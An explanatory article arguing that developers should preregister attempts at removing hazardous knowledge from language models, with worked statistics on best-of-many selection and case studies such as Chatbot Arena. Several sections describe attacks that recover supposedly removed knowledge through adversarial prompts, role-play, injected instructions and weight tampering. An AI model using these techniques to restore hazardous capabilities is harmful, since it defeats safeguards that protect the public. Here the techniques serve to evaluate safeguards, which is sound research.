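# Preregistering unlearning attempts to prevent selective reporting of successes

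## What is an unlearning attempt, and what would it mean to preregister one?

Unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Developers use it when a model has learned something it should not hold, such as a way to make a pathogen more dangerous or a private person's address. Preregistration means filing a time-stamped plan with a third party before doing the work. Medicine has relied on it for about two decades because researchers tended to publish the trials that worked and leave the others unpublished. Under the proposal, a developer would register every unlearning attempt in advance, along with the tests it plans to run, and publish the results whatever they are.

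Suppose a developer wants to remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens from a language model before release. It tries twenty methods and tests each resulting model. Nineteen fail. Some of the models still answer the virology questions, a few can no longer do ordinary biology, and a couple seem to have lost the knowledge until brief retraining brings it back. The twentieth passes, and the developer shows only that one to a regulator. The reported results are accurate, but the more methods the developer tries, the more likely it is that one passes by luck, and a regulator who doesn't know about the other nineteen can't account for that.

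Each of those twenty is an *attempt*, meaning one planned effort to remove stated knowledge from a stated model by a stated method. An attempt may include many *runs*, each a single execution of the method with one setting and one random seed. Twenty attempts could easily include several hundred runs.

### What the engineers change

Unlearning personal data has a clear standard of success, at least in theory. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits the training data into a part to forget and a part to retain. Unlearning is *exact* if it produces the same distribution of model parameters as retraining from scratch on the retained part alone. Retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, so in practice developers settle for approximations.

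For pathogens, even the standard is unreliable, because nobody can list every document from which a model learned its virology. Xu and colleagues point out that facts and capabilities may come from unknown records. The developer therefore has to define the target some other way, often with a set of texts or questions, and that choice affects the result.

Most methods that work by optimisation minimise some version of

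$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega$$

where $L_f$ is low when the model does badly on the target knowledge, $L_r$ is low when it does well on everything the developer wants to keep, and $\Omega$ penalises straying far from the original model. The three weights are dials, and engineers have to find settings for them. In one set of experiments that Xu and colleagues describe, turning up the weight on retained material at first improved both forgetting and general ability, then began to damage the forgetting. Nobody gets this right on the first go. Soheil Feizi, whose group has a rival method that works from saved training snapshots, describes the usual approach in University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory* as forcing a finished model to forget "through trial and error".

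The methods fall into a few families:

- Output-based methods raise the model's error on the target text. Plain gradient ascent does this crudely and can wreck general language ability; negative preference optimisation (NPO) eases off on examples the model already finds improbable.
- Representation methods, of which RMU is the best known, push the model's internal activations on target text towards a fixed random vector and hold the activations on other text near their original values.
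- Editing methods look for the particular directions in the weights that carry a concept, and alter those.
- Prompt-based methods leave the weights alone and place altered examples or learned prompts in front of each query.

Some developers add a further stage in which they simulate an attacker trying to recover the knowledge and train the model to resist.

A model that stops giving an answer may still contain the knowledge behind it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the knowledge under ordinary prompting. In representation-level attenuation, the knowledge is weaker inside the model but still there. True forgetting, which the survey calls an open challenge, would withstand even an attacker with full access to the weights. The survey places most gradient-based methods at the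 level of behavioural suppression.

Decent evidence supports that pessimism. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, used rephrasings, role-play and injected instructions to try to extract a standard set of facts about invented authors from models that had gone through unlearning. According to 何 (2026), in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, the attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time on models treated by four fine-tuning methods, compared with 87.5% on a model with no unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a gap between knowledge that looks forgotten and knowledge that resists recovery, which seems to understate the problem.

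### Measuring success

The commonest measure is a question-and-answer score compared with chance. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing about the subject gets about 25%, so an engineer hopes to see the score fall to roughly that level. (A score far *below* 25% would be a bad sign, since a model needs some grip on the right answer to avoid it so reliably.)

Even this simple measure can be reported in more than one way. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data, and reported a 33% relative reduction in harmful capability against the random baseline. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* also gives the raw scores, which fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The figures agree if chance is 25%, because the model then started 8.7 points above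 chance and lost 2.9 of them, which is a third. Both "a third of the harmful capability" and "three percentage points" correctly describe this result, but they give rather different impressions of its size.

Relearning tests check for hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger let an attacker retrain the model on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then measure the model's accuracy on *other* facts of the same kind, chosen so that nobody could guess them from the first batch. As *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* explains, the retraining should get the model to try to answer. If the information has left the weights, accuracy on the held-out facts should still be low.

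These tests can go wrong too. One of the four datasets in that work consisted of random pairs of names and birthdays, and a reviewer noticed that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. After the researchers fixed the bug, their attack no longer recovered anything on that dataset, and they added a correction to the post saying that unlearning had apparently worked there. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations give the model so much new information that they re-teach the subject, which makes a successful removal look like a failure.

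The remaining measure is whether the model can still do everything else. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project used four general benchmarks to check that filtering biology text out of the training data hadn't made the model safer simply by making it less capable. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) describes an extreme case, a model that a team at Hefei University of Technology had treated with an existing unlearning method. When asked which city a person lived in, the model repeated a single word over and over, and it produced the same word when asked the colour of the hair in a photograph. It would have done very well on a test that measured only how much private information it gave away.

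### Who relies on a claim of removal

A regulator or safety auditor might rely on an unlearning result when deciding whether a developer can publish a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so safety may depend on whether the dangerous knowledge has been removed. Companies that build products on a model inherit any knowledge or data that unlearning failed to remove. People whose data went into training are in the weakest position, because European privacy law gives them a right to erasure but they have almost no way to check that anyone has honoured it. Some developers make promises directly to data owners. Ai2 (2025), a research institute, says the design of its FlexOlmo system lets contributors withdraw their data after the model is in use.

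Clear claims of unlearning in a commercial model are hard to find. The nearest is from April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The company did not say in the announcement what the efforts were, how many it made or whether any worked. It said Opus 4.7 was weaker at cyber tasks than its restricted model Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 was also less capable in general, so the comparison is weak evidence that the efforts worked. A capability can also rise despite a developer's efforts to limit it. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from a later model, Opus 5, and that its cyber performance rose anyway. Opus 5 found software vulnerabilities almost as often as the stronger Mythos 5, though it turned far fewer of them into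 working exploits.

Other developers' claims mostly concern filtering. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had filtered the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper, adds that the company reused its filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. Meta also lists filtering among the protections of its Muse Spark model. Filtering isn't strictly unlearning, because it keeps knowledge out of a model instead of removing it afterwards, but it may well work better. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, whereas the unlearning technique that Anthropic and its partner AE Studio tried in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* failed after a little retraining. However, that was a single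 technique, and the people testing it were presenting an alternative. A developer can also try several filters and report only the best one, just as easily as with unlearning techniques, and outsiders learn little about how any developer filters. A researcher complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that developers are "incredibly secretive".

### Two abuses, and two versions of the remedy

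To preregister the pathogen attempt, the developer would name the model, the knowledge and the method, and add an *analysis plan* that fixes the measures, thresholds and calculations. The developer might commit to a score within two points of chance on a named biology test after a stated amount of retraining, and to a loss of no more than one point on a named test of general knowledge. The developer would also choose one of these measures as the *primary outcome*, which determines whether the attempt succeeded.

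Such a plan guards against changing the test after seeing the results. Suppose the model fails the relearning test but does well on plain questions. Without a registered plan, the developer can present the plain questions as the test it had always intended to use. Medical researchers call this outcome switching. It can happen within a single attempt, and it needn't involve conscious dishonesty, since people are good at persuading themselves that the measure that came out well was the sensible one.

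Leaving out failed attempts is a different abuse, and a plan alone does not prevent it. The developer in the example could have written a flawless plan for each of its twenty attempts, followed every plan exactly, and still shown the regulator only the last attempt. A complete list of attempts, held by someone other than the developer, prevents this.

Existing advice on unlearning deals with only one of the two. Xu and colleagues propose a strict rule for declaring a pass: residual knowledge must stay under its threshold for every route, every kind of attack and every point in time within the evaluation, while general ability stays above its own threshold and unrelated changes stay small. They want evaluators to declare all these limits before judging success, and they forbid turning a failure into a pass by dropping the component that failed. The rule is good, but a developer could still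 apply it twenty times and publish only one result. In *PREP-Eval*, a preregistration protocol for AI evaluations in general, Carro, Burnell and colleagues warn that commercial developers have strong incentives to report only the benchmarks and metrics that make their systems look good.

In the strong form of the proposal, a developer registers every unlearning attempt before running it and reports every result. In a weaker form, the developer does this only for attempts it relies on in a certificate, meaning a formal statement to a regulator, customer or court that the knowledge is gone. No government or standards body is known to require anything of the kind.

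The weaker form takes much less work. A lot of unlearning research is exploratory. Engineers try things to find out what is worth testing properly, and filing a plan for each idea would slow them down for little benefit. But the weaker form gives the regulator an honest score only if the registered run is a new test. A developer could run twenty attempts unregistered and register only a repeat of the best one. If the repeat uses a new random seed and questions nobody has yet put to the model, any luck that raised the first score doesn't carry over. If the developer reruns the old questions on the old model, it already knows the result when it files the plan, so registering does nothing to prevent selective reporting. Either way, the nineteen failures stay private, so other developers may repeat them.

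### The medical precedent

Researchers had suspected for decades that published studies gave too favorable a picture. Dickersin and Chalmers (2010), in *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research*, trace the evidence back to surveys of journals, the earliest from 1959, that found implausibly high proportions of statistically significant results. Later surveys of authors and peer reviewers showed that authors were less likely to submit negative findings and reviewers were less likely to recommend publishing them.

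Simes (1986), in *Publication bias*, compared the evidence on treatments for ovarian cancer with and without the unpublished trials, and found that leaving them out changed the conclusions. He proposed an international registry of all clinical trials as a remedy.

Unreported results could do far more harm than a mistaken review article. *Registering clinical trials*, a 1999 editorial in the medical journal BMJ, describes the case of lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. One trial suggested that it increased deaths among people who had suffered a heart attack, but the results went unreported for over a decade. Meanwhile, doctors kept prescribing drugs of the same class, which, by the editorial's estimate, shortened the lives of up to 70,000 people a year in the United States. That figure covers the whole class, and publishing one trial promptly might not have saved all of them.

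Simes's call went largely unheeded for almost twenty years. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication in its members' journals. Two years later the US Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), which required many trials to be registered and their results reported.

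## How does picking the best of many attempts make a removal look better than it is?

Test scores depend partly on luck. A test contains only some of the questions an examiner could have asked, and a model that still has dangerous knowledge will sometimes do badly on those questions by chance. A developer that makes many attempts and reports the lowest score will therefore tend to report one that understates how much dangerous knowledge remains.

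If each attempt has a probability $p$ of passing, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts passes is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

### Twenty attempts at one test

Suppose the developer uses a test of 1,000 four-option questions, and none of its attempts has worked. Every treated model has a true accuracy of 30%, meaning its average score over an unlimited number of similar questions. Chance is 25%, so 30% is the accuracy a model would get if it had retained one answer in fifteen and guessed the rest. The developer counts any score of 28% or lower as a pass.

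The standard error, which measures how far scores typically stray from the true accuracy, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{1000}}\approx 1.45 \text{ percentage points}$$

The pass mark is about 1.38 standard errors below the true accuracy, so a single attempt wrongly passes by luck about 8% of the time. With twenty attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 83%, and the lowest of the twenty scores averages about 27.3%.

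| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes at 28% | Average lowest score | Pass mark that keeps the risk of a false pass at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 30.0% | 27.6% |
| 5 | 35% | 28.3% | 26.6% |
| 10 | 58% | 27.8% | 26.3% |
| 20 | 83% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 99% | 26.7% | 25.5% |

A regulator that knows the number of attempts, $N$, can correct for this selection by using the pass marks in the last column. The overall risk of a wrong pass stays within 5% if each attempt's chance of passing wrongly is at most $1-0.95^{1/N}$. That limit is 5% for a single attempt and about 0.26% for each of twenty, so the pass mark falls from 27.6% to 25.9%.

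Some successful removals will also fail the stricter mark. A model that has lost the knowledge completely would meet the 27.6% mark about 97% of the time, but the 25.9% mark only about 75% of the time. A longer test largely solves this. With 4,000 questions, the standard error halves, the mark for twenty attempts rises to about 28%, and almost every successful removal meets it.

Only the developer knows $N$, but the regulator can still calculate the largest number of attempts at which a result would remain convincing. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) does this for published rankings of language models. By the same approach, the reported score of 26.5% in the example is convincing at the 5% level if the developer made no more than six independent attempts.

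### Shared questions make the effect smaller

These figures overstate the problem if every attempt is tested on the same 1,000 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that even unrelated models' scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together, because the models tend to miss the same ones. Twenty attempts with similar mistakes therefore give the developer fewer than twenty independent chances of a lucky score.

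Yang and Chen handle this with a formula that splits each score's luck into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two scores, the chance of at least one pass in the example becomes

$$1-\mathbb{E}_G\left[\Phi\left(\frac{1.38-\sqrt{\rho}\,G}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^{20}\right]$$

where $G$ is the shared luck, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\mathbb{E}_G$ averages over all values of $G$. The 83% falls to about 47% at a correlation of 0.5, to 34% at 0.7 and to 21% at 0.9. With identical models it returns to 8%, since they all pass or fail together.

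Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that one reason popular benchmarks had remained informative after years of reuse was that the models tested on them were similar. Competing models on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, agreed with each other far more than their accuracy alone would explain.

It's easy to overestimate the correlation, though. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small language model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 maths problems. Across all the questions, the variants' answers correlated at about 0.90. However, the ranking used a plain average of the two benchmark results, and the short maths benchmark produced 91% of the random variation in that average. The variants agreed much less on maths, so their overall scores correlated at only 0.46. That correlation rose to 0.92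 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects within the general-knowledge test instead of single questions, so the estimate depends heavily on what one treats as random.

Over the range of correlations considered, choosing the best of 27 variants was like choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. None of these models had been through unlearning. Twenty different removal methods may produce less similar models than twenty variants of one recipe, which would make the correction for shared questions smaller.

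### Choosing among tests

A developer can be selective about tests as well as attempts. Suppose a removal has failed, but the model still has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests. The chance that it passes at least one is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%, while the chance that it passes all five is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. The same tests are therefore much stricter if the developer has to report every result.

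Real tests are not independent. A model that withholds its knowledge may pass every test that consists of plain questions, so the true chance of five false passes could be far above 0.03%. Requiring a model to pass all five tests also rejects some successful removals. If the tests were independent and each wrongly failed a successful removal 10% of the time, only 59% of successful removals would pass all five. Requiring any four of the five would accept 92% of successful removals and 0.7% of failed ones. A developer might reasonably prefer that rule, but it has to choose the rule before it sees which test the model fails.

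Outsiders usually can't tell how much choosing has gone on. Carro and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest companies. Developers publish these documents to describe a new model's abilities and risks. The cards gave very limited information on whether the developer had run other benchmarks and left them out.

### Chatbot Arena

The best-documented AI case of choosing from many private results comes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Members of the public type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method similar to the one behind chess ratings turns the votes into a score for each model.

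For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) gathered records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected a sample of contests between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models competing under aliases. They found 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A provider could test many variants privately and publish a score for only one.

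The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not tell how much Meta gained, if anything. They ran a simulation instead, but the paper reports its result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

Their experiment on the live leaderboard is more useful. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. With margins of that size, a provider that always kept the better of two identical copies would gain about six points on average without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

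Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this.

The operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objecting that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and no leaderboard data. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. They also correctly noted that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than normal statistical error, but a provider that keeps the better score benefits from that error. An 11-point gain could also move a model up several places, since four models fell within a 17-point gap.

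LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test privately, and that it published scores only for models available to the public. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed by an earlier version of that last argument. He thought it skipped over the paper's point, since a provider may well have released a model because it scored best.

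The two sides also wanted different remedies. Singh and colleagues asked the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, which would amount to a register of results. LMArena preferred to collect more evidence. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena said it would mark the released model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes.

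### The case for a fresh test

A developer could make LMArena's argument against registering unlearning attempts, which is that each attempt produces a different model and some really are better than others, so trying twenty and keeping the best is ordinary engineering. If luck has inflated the best model's score, the argument goes, a new test with new questions will correct it, so the developer doesn't need to report the other nineteen.

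The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes real differences between variants from random error in their scores. It treats only the error as a problem, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

Now suppose the twenty models in the worked example differ in true accuracy, with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of the twenty scores will average about 25.4%, but the model that got it will have a true accuracy of about 27.0% on average. Picking the lowest score therefore gives a real improvement of about 3 points over the average model, and luck makes the improvement look about 1.6 points larger. A fresh test of the chosen model would average 27.0%, its true accuracy.

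Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured something similar with real models. They used two automatic tools to search for prompts that would raise eleven language models' scores on maths and law questions. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to pick it was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference figure. Some of that gap is a real advantage of the winning prompt, because the reference gives nearly equal weight to every shortlisted prompt, including the poor ones. When they instead chose the winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half, the average was 0.2 to 1.8 points lower than with the winner's original score, depending on the subject and the tool.

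So the objection is largely right about selection error. A regulator that wants one model's score on one sound test can measure it with questions the developer has never seen. The score will still have some random error, but a longer test reduces it.

### What a fresh test leaves unsolved

Using new questions does not make a weak test stricter. A model that has learned to withhold its knowledge of viruses will probably also withhold it when asked new questions of the same kind. A developer whose model has failed a relearning test can therefore submit it for a new round of plain questions and expect it to pass again. This matters a great deal because unlearning tests vary so much in strictness.

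Chatbot Arena may have the same weakness. Singh and colleagues trained a model on conversations from the leaderboard, which raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that an AI model judges Arena-Hard, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. If it does, models trained this way would keep scoring higher as new votes come in.

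Preregistration does not automatically fix a weak test either. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can preregister a measure that is a poor guide to success in real use. But a register that covered every test would show that the developer had run the relearning test and left it out.

A fresh test also gives little information about how reliable a *method* is. A company that wants to use the same method on its own model needs to know whether it worked in one of twenty attempts or in nineteen. Zhang and colleagues formally define a procedure's performance as the average result on new data if someone ran the whole procedure again from the start, which the winner's own score does not measure.

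An unlearning method's results can vary a lot from one starting model to another. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained 75 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, and ran each method ten times on every copy. One method always gave the same result on the same copy, but across copies, accuracy on the class it was supposed to remove had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. The researchers had corrected an error in that method's code without retuning its settings, which may have widened the spread. Another method hardly varied on the same task. Results also depended on the starting model in language models.

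The nineteen failures matter even to a regulator that cares about only one model, because they affect how much it should trust a pass. In the original example, the test passes about 8% of models whose true accuracy is 30% and about 99% of models that have lost the knowledge. If a model passes both the original test and a fresh one, the chance that the removal failed anyway is under 1% when half of the developer's attempts succeed, but about 12% when only 5% do. Without a record of failures, the regulator can't tell which of these chances applies.

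Finally, a developer can keep taking fresh tests until it passes one. If only the random seed changes between submissions, each has an 8% chance of a false pass, and the developer will need about twelve submissions on average to get one. The questions also stop being fresh if the developer learns its score, adjusts the model and takes the same test again, which is a natural thing to do. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post by one of Hofman's co-authors, describes a study in which six PhD students worked on a prediction problem under a preregistration protocol. The researchers asked the students what else they might have tried if their test results had been disappointing, and half described steps that could have biased the result, such as retuning the model and going back to the test data.

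Drug manufacturers have done the same with batches of medicine. The US drug regulator's guidance, the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), describes firms that retested a sample until it passed and then disregarded the failures without scientific justification. The agency calls this "testing into compliance". It advises firms to fix the maximum number of retests in advance and to report every result. A single failure does not always prevent a firm from releasing a batch. In one of the agency's examples, a drug should contain between 90% and 110% of the stated dose, and a sample measures 89.5%. Seven retests give results close to 99%, and after a full investigation finds nothing wrong, the firm may decide to release the batch.

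A batch of medicine stays the same between retests, whereas a developer may have improved its model. Regulators should want developers to fix a failed model and submit it again, so a low limit on submissions could do harm. Regulators could instead count the submissions and make the pass mark stricter each time. If one body runs all the tests, it can keep that count without seeing the developer's private work. If developers can choose between several testing companies, each company sees only the submissions it receives, so someone has to keep a shared list.

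## How much do unlearning results depend on the test chosen?

Unlearning results differ a great deal from test to test, so a developer can pick a flattering one. One test may suggest that a model's knowledge of a subject is gone while another suggests that it remains, and either test can be wrong.

Feng and colleagues looked for errors in the tests used to show that unlearning has failed. Many of these tests use WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. In one kind of test, a program searches for a string of text that makes the model answer correctly when added before each question. Earlier researchers had found a string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the biology questions to nearly 55%, which looked like a sign that the model still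 had the knowledge.

Feng and colleagues pointed out that the string might contain the answers. A string of that length can hold about 1,500 bits of information, and they estimated that answering 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions correctly takes about 1,430 bits. That shows only that the string was long enough, so they also trained a small model on the test questions until it had more or less memorised them, and searched for a string that worked on that model. When they gave this string and the questions to the original model, without the extra training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string can carry knowledge into a model. But the original model had not undergone unlearning, so the string might instead have helped it use knowledge it already had.

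Their evidence on retraining is stronger. TOFU is a standard set of questions about invented authors. The language model Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so its training data could not have included these authors. After training on some of the questions, Phi-1.5 did significantly better on the others, even though those concerned different authors. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess the answers. A relearning test that uses TOFU could therefore show "recovered" knowledge in a model that never had any.

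Plain questions can also make a failed removal look successful. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with RMU, in which the treated model scored 29.9% on the biology questions. After retraining on five examples of material it was meant to keep, the model scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five such examples could hardly have taught it that much biology, so the knowledge was probably still there.

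Results also depend on how the examiner scores answers. With the string in front of each question, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the examiner took the most probable letter from A to D as its answer, but 26.3% when the examiner checked the text it wrote. In another comparison, NPO slightly reduced the model's success at choosing the right letter but tended to increase its success at writing out the right answer, and a developer could honestly report either result.

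Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and reflect how people will use the model. They want evaluators to limit the information a test may add and to report scores for several question formats side by side. Their experiments covered only a few methods and academic question sets, but that is enough to show that the errors occur.

### Two safeguards that failed on re-examination

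Some well-known results did not hold up under further testing. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in December 2024) re-examined two methods for protecting models whose weights anyone can download. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) removes knowledge of weapons and then trains the model to resist relearning it. Representation Noising (RepNoise) pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, called it the first method to prove robust under the rigorous tests its developers considered.

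Qi and colleagues used the public TAR model and the original code to run three of the original relearning tests five times each, with different random seeds. The original paper had reported that two of these tests recovered no biology knowledge and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. All three figures fell within the range of the new runs, so there is no reason to think anyone misreported them. But in each test, the highest of the five runs exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

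The original RepNoise code presented the retraining examples in the same order every time, so repeating the test always gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the most harmful of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three learning rates they tried. Replacing the custom training software with a standard package made retraining succeed more consistently against both RepNoise and TAR. A small change to the training schedule had the same effect against TAR.

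Formatting also affected the score of an early version of the TAR model. It scored about 25%, chance level, when the examiner compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or another AI model read the full answers. The second version no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

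They also objected to how the original paper summarised its results. The paper tested TAR against 28 "adversaries" and gave the mean result in its main table, but 20 of the 28 used the same kind of retraining on the same dataset with different settings. An attacker needs only one approach that works, so a good average over many similar approaches is not very reassuring.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) instead scores each model by its highest accuracy across a varied set of adversarial prompts. This suits security better, but it introduces the opposite selection effect. If scores are noisy, the highest of many will overstate how much knowledge the model retains, just as the lowest will understate it. Evaluators therefore need to fix the number of tests in advance even when they intend to report the worst result.

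### Changing the ranking by retraining

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested the resulting models with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the model's weights or internal activity. They also gave each model an unlearning score, where 1 would mean perfect removal. The score rewarded low accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and penalised any loss of general ability.

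| Method | Plain questions | Strongest prompt test | Strongest tampering test | Long-answer quality (0 to 1) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
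| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

ELM did best on plain questions, but after tampering its model scored as high as the original model. TAR had the worst unlearning score but was by far the most resistant to tampering. Its model also had trouble producing fluent text, so part of its low accuracy may reflect general damage. Someone promoting either method would naturally prefer the column of results where it did best, which is the first for ELM and the third for TAR.

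The table already involves some selection. Che and colleagues disclose that they saved eight versions of the model during each unlearning process and reported the one with the highest unlearning score. That score didn't take tampering into account, so the selection probably inflated the plain-question results more than the tampering results.

The re-examinations don't entirely agree. Qi and colleagues recovered more than 60% accuracy from TAR, while Che and colleagues recovered at most 36% from the version they reported. The two groups used different retraining procedures and may have tested different versions of the model. A developer could cite only the second study.

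Unlearning results depend on the kind of retraining as well as the amount. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), methods such as NPO can hold up better than RMU when the retraining uses the subject the model was meant to forget, but worse when it uses other subjects.

Results also depend on how much retraining the test uses. Che and colleagues could undo leading methods within 16 training steps, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000. A claim that a model "resists relearning" therefore means little unless it gives the number of steps. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measured recovery at eight points between 0 and 64 steps and averaged over the whole curve. This leaves less room to pick a convenient stopping point, although the researchers still had to decide where the curve would end.

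### Random seeds

At least three kinds of random seed affect an unlearning result. One affects the training of the original model, another affects the unlearning, and a third affects any retraining in the test. Qi and colleagues varied the third. Lanyon and colleagues, whose image classifiers varied so much from one starting model to another, separated the first two. If researchers train $I$ starting models and run the unlearning method $J$ times on each, the variance of their average result is

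$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance between starting models and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the variance between unlearning runs on the same model. Increasing $J$ reduces only the second term. For one method, UNSIR, the two variances averaged about 39 and 23 when Lanyon and colleagues measured accuracy on the class of images that it should have removed. Ten runs on one starting model would leave a standard error of about 6.4 percentage points, while one run on each of ten models would leave about 2.5.

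Researchers commonly repeat the unlearning run on one trained model instead of training several models, because training a new model usually takes much more compute than another unlearning run. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its unlearning results come from a single training seed.

A single seed can decide which method wins. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) compares how well two methods, RepNoise and BECON, keep models safe under harmful retraining. The main results used one seed, and RepNoise did better in two of the tests. The researchers then repeated those two tests with two more seeds. In one test, RepNoise's harmfulness score rose from 9.6 on the first seed to 46.2 and 42.2 on the others, while BECON's stayed between 32.9 and 34.3. BECON won both tests on both new seeds, although RepNoise kept a very slight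 lead in the three-seed average for one of the tests.

Running extra seeds was a good idea, but the researchers did so only on the two tests that RepNoise had won, so the results don't show whether BECON's wins on other tests would hold with new seeds. A plan that fixed the number of seeds for every test would have avoided this.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* tested an addition to SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, on three training seeds. The unlearning score improved by 0.100, about 30 times the typical variation between seeds. Resistance to relearning also improved on every seed, but by only about three times the gain's standard deviation. Three seeds may be plenty to support the claim about the unlearning score but rather few for the claim about relearning.

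### Settings

The search for good settings can take thousands of trials. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested eight methods, including variants of their own, on three models and five unlearning tasks. They tried 30 settings for each combination, with one unlearning run and one retraining run per setting, so one chart summarises 7,200 runs. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) describes searches of 300 to 800 trials, with five searches for each comparison of methods in the main experiments.

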